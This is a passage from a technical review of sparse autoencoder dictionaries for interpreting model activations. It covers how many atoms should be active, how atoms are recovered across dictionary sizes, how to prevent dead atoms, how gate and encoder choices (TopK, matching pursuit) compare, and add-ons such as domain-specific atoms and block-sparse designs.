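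Allowing too many active atoms can also prevent a dictionary from learning the true features. Suppose A and B always appear alone, but two atoms may be active. The atoms (0.98, −0.20) and (−0.20, 0.98) can then reconstruct both features exactly, as can many other pairs, so minimizing the error does not favor the true pair. In the artificial data, using too many active atoms did less damage than using too few, and the damage was easier to undo. A dictionary with 18 active atoms still recovered many features correctly. Training that began with 20 active atoms and came down to 11 ended with the correct features, while training that began with 2 and went up to 11 did not.

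For real models, nobody knows the right number of active atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average overlap between pairs of atoms as a guide, because it was lowest at the correct number in the artificial data. In dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active atoms. Classifiers that could use only a few atoms also did best near 200. If 200 is about right, most public dictionaries are too sparse, since they very commonly have fewer than 100 active atoms.

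The evidence for 200 active atoms is only suggestive. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of active atoms, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low. In the earlier absorption study, single atoms detected first letters best in dictionaries with 25 to 100 active atoms, so the best number may depend on the feature. The result for artificial data is firmer, and it means that comparing dictionaries by variance explained can favour the wrong one when few atoms are active.

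### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that large dictionaries with enough active atoms should find the same features again and again. Their theory assumes that a model builds each representation from a fixed list of "atomic features", with at most K present on any one input. A dictionary's atoms are directions found by training, and they may or may not match these hypothetical features of the model.

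The recovery principle states that a dictionary of m atoms recovers the most common atomic features, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of the list. Feature i is certain to be among those recovered if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present. T(m) is the sum of these shares over all features rarer than the m-th most common one, so it measures how much a dictionary of size m has to leave out. The constant C does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features pass the test. Peng and colleagues proved this for dictionaries with K active atoms and an error within a constant factor of the best possible, assuming that no two features always appear together. A separate theorem on hierarchies predicts that a large enough dictionary will have atoms that respond to the parent and others that respond to each child.

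The guarantee is weak in practice. If the r-th most common feature is present on a share of inputs proportional to 1/r², and C is about 1, then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the formula covers only the √m most common features. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms would have 64 features covered, and one of 131,072 would have 362. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion of features in simulations and think a stronger theorem should be possible.

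They tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the vectors of 90 million texts, raising the number of active atoms from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. An atom counted as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 atoms in a mid-sized dictionary, 72.6% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama model.

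Dictionaries of 16,384 atoms trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their atoms. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the overlap was at most 15% and typically 1%. This is good evidence that the atoms reflect more than the particular texts in the training set.

The third test used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, single atoms matched the categories best in the two largest dictionaries, at every level. Some parent categories disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. The table shows how often the best Gemini atom for "starts with a" was active on three groups of words.

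| Atoms | Active atoms | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned atoms that blend several atomic features. Suppose the features are pet, dog and cat. A dictionary with one atom learns mostly "pet" with a little of both animals. A dictionary with two atoms learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so neither atom responds to all pets. A dictionary with three atoms can learn all three features. The dictionary of 2,048 atoms fits this description, because its atom for "ab" contained a sizeable component of the general "a" direction.

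However, the largest dictionary had four times as many active atoms as the one that lost the parent, so the parent may have returned because of the extra active atoms rather than the dictionary's size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active atoms. The persistence result is better supported, since they reproduced it with 128 active atoms at every size.

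### How far the findings conflict

The 70% persistence and the 30% overlap between runs are compatible. Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary and looked for its atoms in larger ones. About 2,900 persistent atoms are 70% of a dictionary of 4,096, but only about 2% of one with 131,072. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, which include many atoms for rare features, and also required the encoder rows to match. In both studies of random starts, agreement was better for smaller dictionaries or more frequently active atoms, as we would expect from the recovery principle.

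The models also differ. An embedding model's vector describes a whole text, while the other studies used activations at single tokens, where atoms for fragments of words are common and often do not recur. Peng and colleagues have not tested their predictions on residual streams.

Different assumptions about active atoms help reconcile absorption with the theory. Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that every active atom adds a penalty, so using one atom where two features are present reduces the total penalty. Peng and colleagues' theorem assumes that enough atoms can be active to represent all the features in an input, so using fewer has no benefit. If the parent and child features also vary in strength independently, one combined atom can't reconstruct both accurately, so separate atoms work better.

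In GPT-2, raising the number of active atoms from 32 to 80 reduced the share of atoms recurring in nearly every run from 62% to 50%, and Paulo and Belrose found the same trend in Pythia-160M. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 32 active atoms are too few and about 200 are right, since moving closer to the right number should bring different runs closer to the same true features. The right number may be lower for these small models, or the additional active atoms may mostly represent features that have no unique set of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B from three random starts at each number of active atoms, both below and above 200. Matching the atoms across those starts could show whether the dictionaries agree more near 200.

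## How can the same number of atoms explain more variance?

The most dependable ways to explain more variance with the same dictionary size and average number of active atoms are to prevent dead atoms and to use a gate that doesn't shrink coefficients. Both changes usually improve the atoms too. Choosing the active atoms by a search, instead of a single encoder pass, also raises the variance explained, but in language models it has made the atoms worse. If the dictionary size can change, an encoder that needs less computation makes it possible to train a larger dictionary with the same total computation.

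### Why many atoms start out dead

Dead atoms tend to stay dead because the gate blocks the gradient that would change their encoder rows. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that many atoms are dead before training begins (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*). With identical settings, almost no atoms were dead in dictionaries for GPT-2, but 72% were dead in dictionaries for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures.

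The cause is a large constant offset in the activations. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If an encoder row has a weight of −0.01 on the constant entry, that entry contributes −10 to the atom's pre-activation, and the atom is never active. With a weight of +0.01, it contributes +10, and the pre-activation is positive on every input.

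In general, an atom's pre-activation at the start of training is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is its encoder row and μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, one for each entry. With random encoder rows, the first term varies between atoms γ times as much as the second varies between inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, the second term reaches about 4.26 standard deviations at most, so an atom is dead if its first term is further below zero than that. The expected share of such atoms is

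Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is practically zero for γ = 1, 30% for γ = 8 and 39% for γ = 15, and it can't exceed 50%.

A TopK gate makes this worse because it selects atoms with large positive offsets over the others on every input. If γ is very large, the gate always selects the same 64 atoms, and the other 99.2% of a dictionary of 8,192 is dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of atoms that were never positive and 0.89 with the share that were never selected.

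### Putting dead atoms to work

The simplest remedy is to start the autoencoder's offset b at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term. Training would learn this offset eventually, but too slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of atoms were still dead after two million updates. (The offset is not the dominant direction that massive activations create. It is constant, so it adds nothing to the variance.)

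At one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of atoms were dead after ordinary training and almost none after centring. Simon and colleagues also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching atom.

| Atoms | Concepts matched, not centred | Concepts matched, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary matched more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Centring wasn't enough for the genome model Evo 1. Four of its 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so only atoms aligned with those few directions are selected. Whitening the activations revived the dead atoms.

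A second remedy is to start the encoder as a copy of the atoms (the decoder's transpose). Each atom then first activates on inputs it can help reconstruct, so its early updates are useful. Gao and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the error of GPT-2 dictionaries.

They combined it with an auxiliary loss. During training, they flag an atom as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The main dictionary leaves a residual error e = x − x̂ on each input, and the dead atoms with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is

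‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The second term trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the live ones leave out, until some of them start to activate. It adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations.

Resampling, an older and cruder method, gives dead atoms new weights at intervals during training, usually pointing them towards inputs with a high reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues used four rounds of resampling in the ReLU dictionaries they trained for comparison, which had about as few dead atoms as their TopK dictionaries.

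The auxiliary loss often leaves very few atoms dead. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trained dictionaries of 9,216 atoms on text embeddings, it cut the average number of dead atoms from 2,713 to 38 when 64 atoms were active per input. Dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) had at most 3 dead atoms out of 16,384. But the usual version of the loss applies a ReLU to the dead atoms, so those with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. That is why the loss still left about 25% of atoms dead on ESM3. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaced this ReLU with a leaky one, which turns negative inputs into small negative values instead of zero, and confirmed on artificial data that the gradient then reaches these atoms.

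*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) suggests that keeping more atoms alive helps a dictionary explain more variance. It compares standard dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, which score atoms by dot product, with ones that use cosine similarity. Without the auxiliary loss, the cosine dictionaries had fewer dead atoms and explained more variance.

| Layer | Dead atoms, standard | Dead atoms, cosine | Gain in variance explained |
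|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6% |

With the auxiliary loss on, at least 99% of atoms were in use in both versions, and the variance explained differed by at most 0.4%. The gains in the table therefore probably come from having more atoms in use, not from the scoring itself. Although the two versions explained nearly the same variance, the cosine version did 14.6% better at sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few atoms.

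Preventing dead atoms offers little further gain in language models for a researcher who already follows a current training recipe, because Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead atoms for every language model they tried. It still matters for protein, genome and vision models.

### Gates at equal sparsity

Changing the gate can help more. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, TopK explained about six percentage points more variance than a ReLU gate with an L1 penalty at nearly the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK had a lower error than ReLU at equal sparsity, using GPT-2 dictionaries with 32,768 atoms. TopK also beat ProLU, a close relative of JumpReLU, and was about equal to the gated autoencoder. With 128 active atoms, its lead over ReLU widened as the dictionary grew.

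Shrinkage explains only part of this lead. To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the active atoms on each input and searched for better nonnegative coefficients. In ReLU dictionaries, the coefficients rose on average and the error fell noticeably. In TopK dictionaries, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. The corrected ReLU dictionaries were still worse than the TopK ones.

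The gates that avoid shrinkage are harder to rank. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) says TopK and BatchTopK generally outperform the ReLU family, in which it includes gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. TopK also beat JumpReLU in the Gemma results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. But in *SynthSAEBench*, JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly tied. That comparison was well controlled, because the researchers automatically adjusted JumpReLU's penalty to reach each target number of active atoms and trained every dictionary from five random starts. The studies may disagree because some tuned JumpReLU more carefully than others.

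By most measures, TopK's atoms are also better than those of ReLU dictionaries. Gao and colleagues used simple patterns of tokens to predict when atoms are active. The patterns correctly predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK atoms as for ReLU atoms, with only slightly more false positives. Single TopK atoms were also generally better at detecting the concepts in 61 test datasets. However, far fewer TopK atoms than ReLU atoms recur between training runs in GPT-2. In *SynthSAEBench*, the L1 penalty gave the atoms closest to the true features when the features varied greatly in strength.

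### A fixed or a shared budget

BatchTopK should help when some inputs need more atoms than others. Suppose one input contains 2 features and another contains 6, all of strength 1, and the dictionary has a perpendicular atom for each feature. The TopK and BatchTopK gates may both use 4 atoms per input on average.

| Gate | Active on first input | Active on second input | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
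| TopK, 4 for each input | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, 8 shared | 2 | 6 | 0 |

TopK wastes two places on the first input and misses two features on the second, so it loses a quarter of the total squared length, while BatchTopK reconstructs all of it.

Sharing atoms across inputs can leave the weaker input poorly reconstructed. Suppose the second input's features have strength 3 and the average is only 3 atoms per input. BatchTopK then uses all six atoms on the second input and none on the first, for a total error of 2. TopK reconstructs the first input fully but misses three features of the second, for an error of 27. Over both inputs together, BatchTopK misses 4% of the squared length and TopK misses 48%. But if we average the share missed on each input, BatchTopK misses 50% and TopK only 25%.

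On real activations, sharing seems to gain little. Koriagin and colleagues got almost identical results with the two gates on Llama. Gao and colleagues replaced the TopK gate of finished dictionaries with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active atoms vary. The error was unchanged at the same average number of active atoms, up to the k used in training. Those dictionaries were trained with a fixed number of active atoms, so this test may understate the benefit of letting the number vary.

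### Searching for a better code

A one-step encoder scores every atom against the whole activation, so overlapping atoms can all score highly for the same component. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code, even where the correct code is unique and a search could find it. Its pre-activations are a linear function of the activation, so they vary in no more dimensions than the activation has, while the possible codes vary in many more. The theorem doesn't quantify how much explained variance the encoder loses on real activations.

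Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next:

```
r = x − b                      # what remains to be explained
z = 0                          # all coefficients start at zero
repeat k times:
    i = atom with the largest dᵢ · r
    c = dᵢ · r
    zᵢ = zᵢ + c
    r = r − c dᵢ
return z
```

Each step reduces the squared error by c², so the error never rises. Take the earlier example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the input (1.8, 2.6). The first step picks the third atom with a coefficient of 3.16 and leaves a residual of (−0.096, 0.072). The second picks (0, 1) with a coefficient of 0.072, and the squared error falls from 0.0144 to 0.0092. The one-step encoder, also with two active atoms, had a squared error of 6.4.

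The exact solution uses the same two atoms with coefficients of 3 and 0.2. Plain matching pursuit misses it because it never revises the coefficient of 3.16. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each step, would find it. Gradient pursuit approximates this refitting with less computation.

Inference-time optimisation replaces a finished dictionary's encoder with such a search. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit this way to compare dictionaries without the influence of their encoders, and treated the result as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve. The gain in explained variance is small. It was about one percentage point when Engels and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope. The method doesn't change the atoms, although they may be active on different inputs.

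A larger encoder is an alternative to searching. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2, using an ordinary encoder and one with an extra hidden layer. The larger encoder lowered the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055, while the average number of active atoms fell from 36 to 31. A language model's descriptions of the larger encoder's atoms also predicted their activity better, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6. This is the most encouraging result for stronger encoders, since the dictionary explained more variance and its atoms were easier to describe accurately. But it comes from one layer of a small model, the baseline used an L1 penalty, and the larger encoder has over 11 times as many weights. O'Neill and colleagues call for an explanation of why its atoms scored so much higher.

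### Training with matching pursuit

A search may explain more variance if the atoms are trained with it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, therefore used matching pursuit as the encoder during training. On four vision models, their dictionaries explained more variance than the standard designs at similar sparsity. Users can also change the number of active atoms after training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, found that the error falls steadily as the search adds atoms, whereas a TopK dictionary can get worse when it uses more atoms than in training.

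In language models, matching pursuit explained more variance but learned worse atoms. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained matching pursuit dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at both 85 and 265 active atoms. Matching pursuit explained the most variance in every case and left no atoms dead, even without an auxiliary loss. But it did worse at sparse probing and had much more absorption.

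The absorption is surprising because Costa and colleagues designed the method partly to handle hierarchies of features, and it recovered parent and child features correctly in their artificial data. The "short" example suggests why it can fail. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0.71, 0.71) for "short", and the activation is (1, 1). The search picks the "short" atom first because its dot product with the activation is larger, 1.41 compared with 1. Subtracting that atom's contribution leaves nothing to explain, so the "starts with S" atom stays inactive. An ordinary encoder has to learn a special row to keep that atom inactive, but matching pursuit does it automatically.

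*SynthSAEBench* packed the same 16,384 features into spaces of different sizes, so that the features overlapped more in the smaller ones. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more variance while the other designs explained less, but its atoms matched the true features less well. Matching pursuit apparently lowers its error by using accidental overlaps between directions, without identifying which features are present.

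It is also slow, because each step scores the whole dictionary again and the steps can't run in parallel. 85 active atoms take about as much computation as 85 ordinary encoder passes. Chanin's training runs took about 24 hours, compared with 2 for an ordinary dictionary, and could exceed 100 hours without a limit on the number of steps. Always taking the same number of steps made training over three times faster, and the dictionary explained slightly more variance.

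Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, keep only the first step. They pass the activation through a learned linear map, score all atoms at once and use the same atoms for scoring and reconstruction. This takes as much compute as a TopK autoencoder. They aim to make the atoms more meaningful rather than to explain more variance. On Gemma 2 2B, their atoms did better than those of existing designs on SAEBench's probing tasks, but barely better on a second, harder set.

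### Cheaper encoders

The encoder does most of the computation in a large dictionary because it scores every atom, while the decoder only adds up the active ones. For activations with 4,096 entries, scoring 65,536 atoms takes 268 million multiplications per token, but adding up 50 active atoms takes only about 205,000. Gao and colleagues used this sparsity to reduce computation in every part of training except the encoder's scoring. In theory, this cuts total training computation by up to a factor of six, and the scoring makes up most of what remains. They suggested combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of a network processes each input.

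A Switch autoencoder reduces the computation needed to score atoms by dividing the dictionary into groups and using a small router to choose one group for each input. With 16 groups of 4,096 atoms, scoring takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with 268 million for the whole dictionary. A Kronecker encoder computes short lists of scores and combines them. In the simplest case, it combines two lists of 256 scores into 65,536 pairs, one for each atom, which takes about 2 million multiplications.

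Even large savings in computation would explain only modestly more variance. In Gao and colleagues' formula for the error at a given amount of computation, 16 times as much computation removes 21% of the reducible error. At a budget of 0.00001 of GPT-4's pretraining computation, the unexplained variance would fall from 23.7% to 20.7%. These figures optimistically assume that an encoder that uses less computation is as good as the full one. If each input can use only one group of atoms, a common feature may need a separate atom in every group. In a Kronecker encoder, atoms that share a score can't respond independently. Dictionaries with these encoders would therefore probably explain less variance and contain more redundant atoms than full-encoder dictionaries of the same size, so a fair comparison has to report results at equal size as well as at equal computation.

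*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary without gradient training. Its atoms are actual activations, added when matching pursuit reconstructs them worst from the atoms chosen so far. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and made it possible to build a dictionary for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card. The reconstructions were generally worse than a sparse autoencoder's, though on some models they were about as good.

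## What can be added to a dictionary to capture what it misses?

Researchers can add atoms trained on what a finished dictionary leaves out, or replace single atoms with richer units such as groups of directions. The largest gains so far come from adding atoms for a kind of text that the dictionary handles badly. Adding 1,024 atoms to one dictionary raised the variance it explained on Russian text from 46% to 73%. Groups of directions, and models that use earlier tokens, can match some structure in the activations better, but there is little evidence that they explain more variance than an ordinary dictionary with the same resources.

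### Training on the residual error

In a two-stage dictionary, the first stage is an ordinary dictionary whose weights stay frozen. It leaves a residual error e = x − x̂₁ on each activation, and the second stage learns to reconstruct that error. The full reconstruction is the sum of both outputs:

x̂ = x̂₁ + ê

Only the second stage's own error remains, so the unexplained fractions multiply:

FVU_total = FVU₁ × FVU₂

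Here FVU₂ is the share of the squared residual error that the second stage leaves unexplained. If the first stage explains 70% of the variance and the second explains 30% of the remainder, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% stays unexplained, and the two together explain 79%. But the combination is also larger than either stage. If each stage has 16,384 atoms with 20 active, the combination has 32,768 atoms with 40 active.

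A single dictionary with that budget might do about as well. Doubling both the number of atoms and the number of active atoms cuts the error by about 26%, based on interpolation between the Gemma results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. That would reduce the unexplained variance from 30% to 22%, so one larger dictionary would explain 78%. A second stage is worthwhile only if it explains clearly more than a quarter of what the first missed.

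Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this comparison with eight stages, each trained on the error left by all the earlier ones. The single dictionary had as many atoms as the eight stages combined, about 130,000, and a similar number of active atoms.

| Model | First stage alone | One large dictionary | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 87.5% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
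| Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.5% |

The eight stages outperformed the single dictionary every time, by a wide margin on Gemma. Both used the same number of atoms and active atoms, but the eight stages used more computation, taking about 125 hours to train on Gemma compared with 60 for the single dictionary.

We can learn little about sparse dictionaries from the Pythia result. Each of the eight stages keeps 128 atoms, so up to 1,024 can be active on an activation with only 768 entries, and almost any set of that many atoms could reconstruct it. Gadgil and colleagues trained each design five times and found the closest match for every atom in the other runs. For the single Pythia dictionary, the average cosine similarity was 0.20, compared with about 0.17 for random directions. For the eight-stage version, it was 0.68.

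Part of the gain may come from better encoding rather than better atoms. Each later stage encodes the residual error instead of the original activation, so the eight encoders together work like an eight-step search. Matching pursuit also explains more variance by encoding in steps. Giving the single dictionary a multi-step encoder would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Adding atoms for one kind of text

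A second stage needs far fewer atoms if it only has to cover one domain. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) call their version SAE Boost. They started with a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B that was trained on educational web pages and had about 50 active atoms. For each domain, they trained 1,024 new atoms, with an average of 5 active, on the first dictionary's residual error over a billion tokens.

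The new encoder takes the original activation as input, so both stages can run in parallel. The second stage has no decoder offset, so it leaves the original reconstruction unchanged when none of its atoms are active.

The table also shows what happened when they instead continued training the whole original dictionary on the domain's text, without adding atoms.

| Text | Original dictionary | With 1,024 new atoms | Original, retrained on the domain |
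|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 44.8–51.7% |

The new atoms halved the unexplained variance on Russian text, with about five more active atoms per token. On Japanese text, they raised the variance explained from 34.8% to 69.5%. Results on general text hardly changed. Using the new atoms for all three domains at once also worked, explaining 77.0% of the variance on UN debates and 71.5% on general text.

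Such large gains from five active atoms suggest that the original dictionary made similar errors on most tokens of a language. For example, if it misses a component that all Russian text shares, one new atom can correct that error on every Russian token. Adding the average error on Russian text as a fixed offset would test this explanation without any new atoms.

Training on the residual error doesn't seem essential. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues also added 1,024 atoms directly to the original dictionary and trained only those. This explained as much as SAE Boost on UN debates (77.4%) and slightly more on chemistry (72.6%) and Russian (74.1%). It used more active atoms, 71 instead of 62 on Russian, and lost up to about one percentage point on general text. Copying over the atoms that had changed most during retraining did much worse, explaining 50.5% on Russian.

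The amount of training matters more. Second stages trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

All these methods used the same number of added atoms and training tokens, but not the same number of active atoms. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues also retrained the original dictionary on mixtures of general and domain text, and SAE Boost gave a better balance between the two kinds of text. They did not train a new dictionary from scratch on such a mixture, which would be the fairest alternative. If only one domain matters, the retrained dictionary is the best of those in the table. It explained 8 to 12 percentage points more than SAE Boost within the domain, with no added atoms and up to 12 fewer active atoms.

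O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries only on medical text, using 195,000 questions with answers (about 50 million tokens). The dictionaries had 16,384 to about a million atoms and were trained on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general dictionaries of equal size and sparsity. A linear map could also predict less of the medical dictionaries' residual error, as we would expect if they had learned features that the general ones lacked. The paper's examples of medical atoms include ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while its examples from Gemma Scope include atoms for "often" and for "a" and "an".

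The size of this advantage is uncertain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby report results for the medical dictionaries only on text in the same uniform question format used in training. They also trained the dictionaries on 49 million of their roughly 50 million tokens and describe no separate test set. The largest dictionary had only 47 training tokens per atom, so it could have fitted particular passages.

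### Atoms that span a subspace

More straight atoms are an inefficient way to cover a feature that lies on a curve or in several dimensions. A block-sparse dictionary replaces each atom with a block, a small group of perpendicular directions that become active together:

x ≈ b + Σ_g D_g z_g

D_g holds the directions of block g, and z_g is a vector of a few coefficients that give a position within the block. The gate keeps the k blocks whose z_g has the largest norm and sets the others to zero.

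A block of two directions reconstructs points on a circle exactly. An ordinary dictionary can do the same with four atoms, two of them active, so the block saves directions but not coefficients. A fair comparison therefore has to count a block of three directions as three active coefficients. The main advantage of a block is that it can represent the whole circle by itself, with two coefficients that give each point's position on the circle.

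*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduced this design for vision models, reports that the variance explained on held-out data rose with block size, dictionary size and the number of active blocks. Larger blocks use more coefficients when the same number of blocks is active, so the rise with block size isn't evidence of greater efficiency.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, compared block and ordinary dictionaries fairly on artificial data. They built 128-dimensional activations from 128 features, half of them straight and half curved, with four present at a time. The block dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions each, with four blocks active at a time. The ordinary dictionary had the same number of parameters and 12 active atoms. For each feature, they took the block or atom whose activity correlated best with it and measured how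 much of the feature's contribution that block or atom reconstructed.

| Dictionary | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Atoms grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. The second row is the fairer baseline, because no single atom can reconstruct a feature with two or three dimensions. These scores measure concept coverage, so they don't show that blocks explain more of the total variance.

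A feature can also be split between blocks. Even with exactly one block per feature, some curved features were split between two blocks, each covering different directions. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature was split. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by preventing two strongly overlapping blocks from being active on the same input, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labelled objects in images as a guide to try to keep each concept in one block.

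Choosing the block size is also difficult. Three unrelated straight features can share a block of three directions, though the block is meant to represent a single multidimensional feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but none of their four selection rules matched features to blocks of the right size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks a block's unneeded directions, so its effective size can adapt to the feature.

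Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a block crosscoder with 8,192 blocks on real activations from two vision models. It explained 71% of the variance for DINOv3 and 66% for CLIP. They give no figures for an ordinary crosscoder with the same budget.

### Curved atoms and always-on directions

A block fills a flat subspace, although the feature may occupy only a curve within it. A decoder with a squared term could follow the curve more closely:

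output = d + t·u + t²·q

Here d, u and q are learned directions and t is one coefficient. For points on the unit circle within 30 degrees of (1, 0), using d = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and the point's second entry as t leaves a squared error of up to 1.8% of the point's squared length. Adding q = (−0.5, 0) reduces that to less than 0.01%, still with one coefficient. But the curved atom has three directions to learn, so a fair comparison would give an ordinary dictionary three atoms for each curved one. If the feature's strength varies as well as its position, the curved atom also needs a second coefficient, and a flat block with two coefficients already represents this arc exactly.

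A few always-on directions can be added to capture signals present on most tokens. Their coefficients can be positive or negative, and they don't compete for places among the active atoms. Each direction still adds one coefficient on every token, as one more active atom would. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising the number of active atoms from 32 to 33 in a dictionary of 131,072 explains about 0.2% more of the variance. An always-on direction is worth adding only if it explains more than that beyond what the dictionary already explains.

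Massive activations create a dominant direction. Giving this direction its own coefficient helped considerably in Qwen-2.5-7B but made little difference in most of the other models that Delisle and Tan studied, so adding always-on directions is not a general fix.

### Separating what past tokens predict

Some always-present signals come from earlier in the text, and an ordinary dictionary has to encode them again at every token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations' intrinsic dimension grows with position in the text, while a dictionary's limit on active atoms stays the same. They also found that a weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. (This overstates how predictable activations are, because it fits up to 500 weights to each one.)

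Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part by combining codes from earlier tokens, weighting each based on the current activation. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, which is the novel part. Both parts use the same atoms, but the sparsity limit applies only to the novel part.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text and 75% on code, the same as a BatchTopK dictionary. On simple stories it explained 73%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. These comparisons don't count the predictable part's coefficients, and the method also has attention weights that BatchTopK lacks. If both were counted, the method would probably look less efficient than an ordinary dictionary.

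The split is more useful for separating slow changes from fast ones. Lubana and colleagues compared each code with the slowly changing component of the activations, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 and the BatchTopK code 0.35. In stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also aims for atoms whose activity changes more smoothly. In its test on unrelated passages joined together, different atoms became active for each passage, although some stayed active into the next.

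Some evidence suggests that earlier tokens could reduce the error directly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary reconstructs a token better when it adds a contribution from atoms that were active a few tokens earlier. The improvement disappeared in control data with shuffled activations, so it depends on the order of the text. The fitted weights for the immediately preceding token were mostly positive, so part of what the dictionary missed lay along atoms it had just used.

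## Is a dictionary that explains more variance more useful?

Explaining more variance does not reliably make a dictionary more useful. As dictionaries grow, their atoms become easier to describe, but most designs become worse at isolating a concept in a few atoms. Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are the right tool for many of the tasks they were built for.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using only one active atom for each. Such a dictionary would be a list of the activations, with no information about what any of them represents.

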